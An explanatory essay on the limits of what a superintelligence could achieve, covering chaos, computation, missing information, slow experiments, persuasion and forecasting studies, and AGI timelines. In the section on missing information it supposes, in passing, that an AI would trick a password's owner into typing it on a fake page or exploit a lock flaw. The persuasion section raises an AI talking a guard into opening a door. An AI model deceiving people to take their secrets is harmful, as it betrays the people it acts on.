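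Weather is chaotic. Forecasters can predict it in some detail for about ten days, after which their simulations are less accurate than a forecast of the average for the place and season. If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, instruments ten times as accurate would extend that range by less than a week.

A planner can get what it wants from a chaotic system without predicting it. Professional pinball players mostly keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the board. They catch it with a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores well and brings it back. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce wouldn't need to predict far ahead, because the error would have only one bounce to grow. Chaos can even help, since a small push has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA used small engine burns and repeated passes of the Moon to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet.

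A planner can steer a system only while it can keep measuring and intervening, and steering is harder when someone else is working against the planner. Where steering is impossible, preparation may be enough. A roof, for example, keeps people dry even though they can't predict the weather a month ahead.

### Calculations that are too long

Many ciphers use a 256-bit key, which has 2^256 possible values, or about 1.2 × 10^77. If a computer at room temperature erased one bit for each key it tried, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^56 joules, even at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. That is more than a trillion times the roughly 10^44 joules the Sun will give out in its lifetime.

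A reversible computer could avoid most of the erasing, but it would still have to try the keys. Sandberg's planet-sized computer Zeus could perform at most 10^49 operations a second. At one operation per key, trying them all would take Zeus more than 20 billion times the present age of the universe.

Both calculations assume that there is no shortcut to trying keys one after another. Nobody has proved this for any cipher in common use, and one partial shortcut is already known. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover showed that a quantum computer could search N possibilities in roughly √N steps, which is about 2^128 steps for a 256-bit key. At one erasure per step, the search would take about 10^18 joules, as much electricity as the world generates in three days.

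The obstacle is then time, because at a billion steps a second the search would take about 10^22 years. A million machines working together would make it only a thousand times faster. The key is still safe from this shortcut, but a single discovery made the original energy argument useless.

Many hard problems also allow an answer that is nearly right. Finding the shortest route through a thousand towns may take far too long, but a quick method can guarantee a route at most 50% longer. Physicists also rely on approximations. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, and an exact description of them on a grid with ten points in each direction would need 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Simpler equations still give useful answers about salt.

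Better approximations can take a lot of computation. If a method's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, a calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons takes almost two years for 1,000. A superintelligence might find a faster method, like AlphaFold, which learned to predict many protein shapes from known examples. But success on one problem doesn't guarantee a good approximation for the next, and for some problems no approximation would help, such as finding a cipher key, where a key with one wrong bit is useless.

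### Information that nobody has

Suppose that someone tossed a coin a century ago, told nobody the result and left no trace of it. A superintelligence asked for the result could do no better than guess. The rule for updating beliefs on evidence, Bayes' theorem, shows why:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if heads)/P(evidence if tails)

If all the surviving evidence is equally likely whichever way the toss went, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. More thought can't change them either, because the evidence contains no information about the toss.

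More intelligence also doesn't help with guessing a random secret. A password of ten random lower-case letters has 26^10 possible values, about 1.4 × 10^14. An AI that had talked to the password's owner for a month would still have only about one chance in 140 trillion of guessing it on the first try. Its chances would be much better if the owner had made up the password, because people often choose names and familiar words.

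The limit applies to deducing missing information, not to obtaining it. In practice an AI would probably not guess the password, since it could trick the owner into typing it on a fake page or look for a flaw in the lock.

People also mistake inaccessible information for missing information. In AD 79 Vesuvius turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum to charcoal, and many fall apart when unrolled. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages inside one that was still rolled up. An upper bound based on missing information is therefore safe for the coin toss, which left no trace by definition, but much less safe for a real event.

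### Experiments that take their own time

Some facts are neither recorded nor deducible, so somebody has to measure them. To find out whether a drug lets mice live longer, even an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person has to wait for mice to grow old, which takes two years or more.

A superintelligence could still save a lot of time by choosing better experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 ingredients spoils a mixture, and that each test takes a week. Testing the ingredients one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average, while testing half of them together, then half of the suspect half, and so on, would take only ten.

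A cleverer design finishes in one week. Each ingredient gets its own ten-digit binary number, and ten samples are prepared. The first contains every ingredient whose first digit is 1, the second every ingredient whose second digit is 1, and so on. The pattern of spoiled samples gives the number of the ingredient responsible. This takes ten tests, as before, but they can all run at once. No design can take less than a week, because each test takes that long.

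Running experiments all at once is harder when each depends on the result of the last. A laboratory could try all 32 combinations of five successive yes-or-no choices together, but 20 choices would give about a million. An AI could replace some experiments with simulations, but it would need measurements to know whether the simulations were right.

### Amodei's diminishing returns

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had already applied this kind of reasoning to AI as a whole in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that a research project may have plenty of intelligence but be short of something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, physical laws, and human constraints such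 as clinical trial rules.

Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Constraints from people limit what an AI may do rather than what it can do, and Amodei assumes that a well-designed AI would respect them.

He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in time, perhaps by developing cell experiments that make animal experiments unnecessary. His estimate for biology assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they could make major discoveries at least ten times as often as people do, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

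Amodei gives three main reasons for thinking that biology is limited by a shortage of talent. A small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Finally, successful projects are often small ones that few people believed in.

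Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These positions are consistent if some delays have a fixed length, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 years in one. Laboratories would still have to build new instruments and run a few rounds of experiments, which could use up most of a single year. Over ten years, many projects could go through those delays at the same time.

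Amodei treats clinical trials similarly. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the benefit needs about a hundredth as many. A trial still has to last long enough for the benefit to appear, and he allows about a year per drug.

He makes clear that the estimate is an informed guess. The CRISPR example also benefits from hindsight, because nobody has counted the equally promising ideas that researchers followed for 25 years without success. Much of the speed-up would have to come from choosing the right experiments, which was a serious weakness of the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly estimates that AI that can replace human researchers would produce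 a century of technological progress in a decade.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Machines dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, but they argue that speed matters little in most areas, and that in many others chance causes unavoidable errors and people already do about as well as possible.

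They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that the predictions are hard to make precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for small human failings such as impatience.

These ceilings have a different basis from the earlier ones:

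| Task | Basis for the ceiling | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an undisturbed pinball | Laws of motion and quantum mechanics | More precise measurement, by a few bounces |
| Find a 256-bit key by trying them all | Arithmetic, plus the assumption that no shortcut exists | A shortcut |
| Name the result of a coin toss that left no trace | Probability theory | Nothing |
| Learn how long treated mice live | The lifespan of mice | A faster substitute for the experiment |
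| Forecast elections | How well the best people do | A better forecaster |
| Persuade people against their interests | How well the best people do | A better persuader |

Only the pinball and the coin toss have ceilings that follow from physics or mathematics without a further assumption about methods. In the last two rows, the evidence is that people have stopped improving, or that even the best are often wrong. This could reflect the limit of the task or only the limit of human ability.

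Sometimes the best people are close to perfect. Marion Tinsley lost only a handful of games of draughts in more than forty years. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so nobody could have improved much on Tinsley's record. Nobody has a similar proof for elections or arguments, so we can't be sure how close the best politicians and debaters are to perfect.

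The difference matters for replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that claims about what it can't do are irrelevant. If that happened, AI could exceed a ceiling inferred from human performance, but it would still be unable to predict the ball's hundredth bounce.

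Even a proved ceiling on performance at a task does not weaken the dominance argument, because an AI that can't beat people at the task may still equal them. Low ceilings are a bigger problem for plans that require superhuman performance at one particular task. For example, a plan that depends on predicting what one person will do on a given day next year is much weaker than one that works whatever the person does.

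### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with people. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

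The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
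|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate experiment, while the other rows combine the first three experiments. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average of 13.9 points. The highest was 9.9 points.

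The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the AI was limited to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

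How fast people can find and type facts partly limits how well they argue in writing, which counts somewhat against the view that speed rarely matters. A debater who could paste in prepared answers might do better, but the experiments didn't allow that.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

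Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

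The study does not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns acts against a person's own interests. They had already objected to a similar test that used charity donations, because people often give to charity anyway. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and very little by giving away part of £1. An online reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, lists the predictions on persuasion and forecasting among claims that events have falsified or soon will, but this overstates the evidence against the persuasion prediction.

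But their reason for the prediction has lost much of its support. If trained people were already near the limit of what a conversation can do, an AI should not have beaten world-champion debaters on topics the debaters chose. The result also sets a modest lower bound, which is that present AIs can shift strangers' opinions in text more than skilled people can, at least for a while. It doesn't show whether an AI could talk a guard into opening a door or be more persuasive than a trusted friend.

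Chaos wouldn't necessarily prevent that either. Parts of the brain can behave chaotically, which may make some of a person's behaviour impossible to predict. But the AI in these experiments didn't need to predict each person's answers. It could respond to each one as it came, like a pinball player who nudges the ball after every bounce.

### Forecasting

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI could overtake its wider community by April and the professionals by mid-2027. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now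 beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

One tournament is weak evidence, because with hundreds of entrants the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled. AIs took three of the top five places, but how impressive that is depends on how many of the entrants were AIs. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter essay, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, although its author works with a company that makes AI forecasters and might have been expected to give the tournaments more weight.

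Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AIs to equal the best people if both were near the ceiling, but we would also see this if AIs were passing the human level on their way up. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. If an event has a true chance p and someone forecasts f, the expected score is

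p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of the event's unavoidable uncertainty and a penalty for the forecaster's error. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22. If all human errors were this small, even a superintelligence could hardly improve on human forecasts.

But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has seen a reliable private poll might correctly put the same event at 95%, which cuts the unavoidable part to 0.0475. Much of the uncertainty about an election a week away comes from missing information, since many voters have already decided but no one has asked them all. A forecaster who gathers more information can therefore do better than anyone could with public news alone.

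Some evidence suggests that skill and effort make a large difference to forecasting accuracy. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, cited in *Hindustan Times*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were clearly not near the limit of forecasting accuracy, and superforecasters may not be either.

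AI's advantage is again mostly speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take the paper's author a week. For one question, an AI read Amharic election results in the files of Ethiopia's electoral board. A person could have done the same with a translator and enough time, but few forecasters would bother for a single tournament question.

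Most questions in these tournaments are about whether something will happen, but a planner needs to know what will happen if it acts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected AIs to gradually improve on such questions, and thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

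## How much confidence a bound can carry

We can score an election forecast after the vote, but nobody can yet score the claim that a superintelligence could build molecular factories. Anyone who wants a probability for that claim has to work it out from the arguments. This takes only a few simple rules, but experts sometimes break even the simplest.

### Weaker claims are safer

If one claim implies another, the implied claim is at least as probable. A Mars base that is ready within ten years is also ready within twenty, so "within twenty years" can't be less likely. This is why confidence can't rise along the five steps from possible to actual. For the same reason, a claim that leaves the method open is at least as probable as one that also specifies the method. "An AI could double its industry in two years" is at least as probable as the same claim with "using robot factories" added.

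AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, and their answers broke this rule. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance for 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date therefore shouldn't be later than the first, but it was 56 years later. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though different definitions and wording may explain part of it.

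Loose definitions cause similar trouble. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Ajeya Cotra recalls a panel discussion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the moderator defined as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of about ten panellists expected it by 2030. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them, they switched to a much weaker definition of AGI.

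A claim can also be too weak to be useful. A superintelligence could almost certainly do something that no person has ever done, but knowing that doesn't help anyone plan. The most useful lower bound is the strongest claim that still has a high probability.

### Multiplying premises and adding routes

Suppose someone claims that an AI could build a certain kind of self-copying factory within ten years. The claim has four premises, and the probabilities here are invented for the example:

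| Premise | Probability if the premises above it are true |
|---|---|
| Physics permits the factory | 0.95 |
| A working design exists | 0.8 |
| The AI can do the research | 0.7 |
| Ten years is long enough | 0.5 |

The probability that all four premises are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.27, so the whole claim is unlikely even though no single premise is. The result is also sensitive to the guesses. If the last three figures were each 0.1 lower, it would be 0.16, and if they were each 0.1 higher, it would be 0.41.

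Each figure must be conditional on the earlier premises being true. Someone who lowers the research figure because a working design may not exist counts the same doubt twice. Splitting a claim into many small premises makes this mistake more likely and can make almost anything look improbable. Ten premises at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, even if half of them restate the others.

Having several routes to the same result raises the probability. If there are three kinds of factory, each with a 0.27 chance, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

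1 − (1 − 0.27)³ ≈ 0.60

The fallback argument for molecular machines, engineered organisms and robot factories uses this arithmetic. But routes are rarely independent, and an AI that is bad at research would fail at all three. If the AI can do the research, each route has a 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.38, chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 0.76. Multiplying by the 0.7 chance that the AI can do the research gives 0.53.

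The difference grows with the number of routes. Ten independent routes would give 0.95, but ten that share the research premise would give only 0.69, and adding more could never raise that above 0.7. With three such routes, raising confidence in the AI's research ability from 0.7 to 0.9 would help about as much as adding seven more routes. Evidence about a premise that several fallbacks share is therefore worth more than another fallback.

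### When the argument itself is wrong

These calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the claim and A means that the argument for it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a design study makes a bound 0.99 probable if its argument is sound. We are 0.8 confident that it is, and we give the bound a 0.3 chance if it isn't, because some other design might work. The result is

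0.99 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.85

The chance that the bound is false has risen from 1% to 15%. Perfecting the study's internal calculation, which means replacing 0.99 with 1, would raise the probability that the bound is true to only 0.86. Raising confidence in the argument from 0.8 to 0.95 would bring it to 0.96.

Ord and his co-authors wrote mainly about tiny probabilities. If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed and one in a thousand that a flaw would mean catastrophe, the true figure is about one in a million. They point out that the same correction lowers very high probabilities. It matters much less for moderate ones. With the other figures unchanged, a bound with a probability of 0.6 would fall only to 0.54.

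They split the ways an argument can fail into three:

- **The theory can be wrong.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which generates extra heat, and the Earth is in fact about 4.5 billion years old.
- **The model can leave something out.** In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. They understood the theory but ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the yield was 15 megatons.
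- **The calculation can contain a mistake.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Castle Bravo also shows that an error can make an upper bound false while leaving the lower bound true. The faulty model predicted a yield of four to eight megatons. The actual yield was more than eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

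The longer an argument is, the more chances it has to go wrong. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in an argument for the safety of a particle collider. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk the argument was supposed to rule out. They consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations more realistic. At that rate, a design study with a hundred calculations has almost a 10% chance of containing a mistake, though many mistakes would be harmless.

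The 31-year plan for dismantling Mercury, which Sandberg also co-wrote, is an example of a model failure because it leaves out waste heat. A more cautious figure for the energy needed to lift the rock would not have fixed this. Ord and his co-authors conclude that cautious inputs are not enough, and that an estimate also has to be robust to errors in theory, model and calculation.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it can fail only for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 0.8 probability of being sound, the probability that both are flawed is 0.04, and the probability that the bound holds rises from 0.85 to 0.96. Physicists used this approach to assess the risk of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would quickly decay. If that was wrong, theory still suggested that black holes could not behave in a way that would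 make the collider dangerous but natural collisions harmless. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars ruled out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly.

Two studies that use the same estimate of friction offer much less protection against error than two independent studies, because an error in that estimate would undermine both. A working example from nature and an engineering calculation share fewer assumptions, so a bound supported by both is more secure.

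### What a date adds

In the passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of AIs taking over research. Either technology would satisfy her claim, but the short deadline makes it much harder to satisfy.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, she says that, probably in the early 2030s, AI will do any remote job better than the best human experts. Such AIs could then use human labour to build robots. Within perhaps a year or two, the robots might run the mines and chip factories needed to make more AIs, though she is very unsure how hard this would be. Even if she is right, running existing kinds of factory is different from inventing a spacecraft that no one knows how to build.

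Epoch AI's complaint about missing estimates of difficulty applies here. Epoch AI observes that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work.

*The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a figure for difficulty. It assumes that 500 more years of human progress would be enough for at least molecular nanotechnology and self-copying probes, so superhuman AI that worked a hundred times faster could develop them in "five years or so". The essay doesn't claim that the work would take all 500 years, so that figure may be generous. But dividing by 100 ignores experiments and construction that can't be sped up. If these took up even 5% of the 500 years, they alone would take 25 years.

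Uncertainty about difficulty matters more for short deadlines than for long ones. As another invented example, suppose we know only that a technology would take human researchers between 10 and 1,000 years, and that each doubling within this range is equally likely, so 10 to 20 years is as likely as 500 to 1,000. The table shows the chance that AI would finish in time at different overall speeds.

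| Overall speed-up | Finished within 2 years | Finished within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 65% | 100% |
| 30 times | 39% | 74% |
| 10 times | 15% | 50% |

An engineer could narrow the range by studying the technology, which would also help answer Hanson's objection that a clear design gives little sense of how far away the technology is.

### When would the clock start?

Cotra's year or two begins only when AIs take over research, and experts disagree about when that will happen. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several forecasters, including the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters and the investor Nathan Benaich, who writes the annual *State of AI Report*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports the latest views of Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, and the business magazine Inc.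 Russia reports those of his co-founder Shane Legg. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an estimate for AI research itself.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benaich | AGI, without a definition | 2027 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
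| Cotra | AI that beats top experts at all remote work | Probably the early 2030s |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050 |

Some of this spread comes from the definitions, and some from who was asked. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analyzed answers from 1,580 people. It thinks the sample had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and 4% said that nobody could ever build it. 6% thought superintelligence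 existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25.

The estimates also change quickly. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was talking about 2030. Legg raised his probability from 50% to 65%. Redwood Research's estimate almost doubled from about 15%, and its author calls such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they might change with more thought. In AI Impacts' surveys, the 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

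If forecasters had taken full account of what they knew, we would expect their revisions to go in both directions. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates suggests that the old estimates were too late, but it doesn't show that the new ones are right. Public statements can also have purposes other than forecasting. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

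Experts disagree even more about what would follow. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, says informed estimates of AI's peak effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to total growth of over 1,000% a year. Cotra explains that each side starts from a different period of history. People who expect slow change point out that growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year for over a century, through electricity, television and the internet. Those who expect fast change point out that growth has sped up over the past 10,000 years, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. They argue that AIs and robots that can make more of themselves would speed it up again.

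Each side also has a general explanation for why the other is wrong. Those who expect slower growth say that every generation thinks its new technology will be different and overlooks the obstacles. Those who expect faster growth, the side Cotra says she leans toward, say that people always assume something will get in the way, but that the obstacles they name only explain why growth would be below 1,000%, not why it would be as low as 2%. These general suspicions make it easy to dismiss an argument about chips or robots without checking it.

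The disagreement is easier to settle when it is about a well-defined milestone instead of the meaning of AGI. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a self-sufficient AI population: AIs, with the chips, power stations and robots they need, that could keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. She thinks one might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not within ten. The AIs and robots would have to be already in use, not just capable of the work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee replies that present humanoid robots are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects. Observers can check whether robot makers close that gap.

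### How forecasts have done so far

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares predictions, including his own, with what happened.

| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
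| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to confirm the result. According to Inc. Russia, in November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof passed all of an independent specialist's main technical checks, but the institute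 that offers a prize for proving the hypothesis had not yet accepted it.

Some forecasts erred in the other direction. Todd finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

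AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) finds bigger errors of this kind. By September it had settled five well-known predictions, and four had failed. AI had not made radiologists obsolete, written 90% of code by the end of 2025, become smarter than any human by then, or joined the workforce that year as independent agents. The correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so these five are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

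Benaich's report grades its own predictions, and counts one as right only if every part of it came true. Of its ten predictions for the previous year, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. Lee points out that the report's prediction of AGI in 2027 will be hard to grade this way because it doesn't define AGI.

Forecasters were mostly too cautious about test scores and mathematics, while several of the bold predictions that failed were about work. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The predictions about work seem closer to claims about factories and spacecraft, because both involve much more than solving problems at a computer. But none of these predictions is about what AIs achieve after they have taken over research, so we can't use them to judge whether Cotra's year or two is too short.

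Her forecast is also conditional, which makes it harder to test. As *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains, prediction markets have to refund bets on a conditional question if the condition never comes true. Likewise, her forecast will never be scored if nobody automates AI research.

### Leaving out the date

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the technological completion conjecture and gives no date for it. In later work, he uses the term "technological maturity" for the point at which a civilisation has nearly all these capabilities.

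The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as fast space travel, rather than particular machines. Bostrom argues that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort is enough or people have reached the same capability by another route. Research funding decisions would then change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive.

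Bostrom compares this to a journey. It may be impossible to say where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. The comparison holds only if she keeps going and a road exists. He accepts that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be consistent with physics but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or it might be within reach but never developed, even though other research continued.

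A bound is more likely to hold if it has no deadline. In the example of the self-copying factory, dropping the premise that ten years is long enough raises one route's probability from 0.27 to 0.53. The research premise also becomes more likely to hold, since a later AI might succeed where an early one failed.

But the conjecture requires development to continue, which becomes less certain the longer the work takes. If there were one chance in a thousand each year that development stopped for good, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Bostrom considers extinction, repeated collapse and a permanent plateau among humanity's possible futures, and any of them could end development before it was complete. A bound with no date is also little use to someone deciding what to do in the next ten years.

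### What no bound covers

**Unknown physics.** A new theory would usually add to what a superintelligence could do, and the old laws would still work in the conditions where people have tested them. A new theory is more likely to undermine bounds that go beyond those conditions, such as claims about probes that survive for billions of years near the speed of light. AI may help people find new theories sooner. In November 2026, according to Inc. Russia, a physicist working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra published a new mathematical approach to combining gravity with quantum theory, which other physicists are still debating. Even if the approach is correct, nobody can say yet what machines, if any, it might make possible.

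**Goals.** Bostrom stresses that having a capability does not mean using it. People learned how to walk on the Moon in 1969, but after 1972 nobody did so for more than fifty years.

Calculations about industrial growth usually assume that nobody opposes the agent. Either of two superintelligences might be able to turn all of Mercury into solar collectors, but they can't both do it. If they fight over the planet, what each achieves depends on the other's choices, and they may destroy much of what they were fighting for. The dominance argument doesn't help here, because the weaker agent in the comparison had no such opponent.

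People may deliberately decide not to build a superintelligence, or a superintelligence may decide to hold back. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but that preference is far from an enforceable agreement. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry's use of capable systems by more than a couple of years.

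How much restraint people want also depends on how fast they expect AI to change the world. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra describes people who worry about catastrophe, expect the change to take anything from a week to five years, and want to stretch it to ten. Many who want to speed AI up expect its benefits to take 50 to 100 years to spread, and hope to cut that to 35. The two groups differ much less in the pace they want than in the pace they expect.
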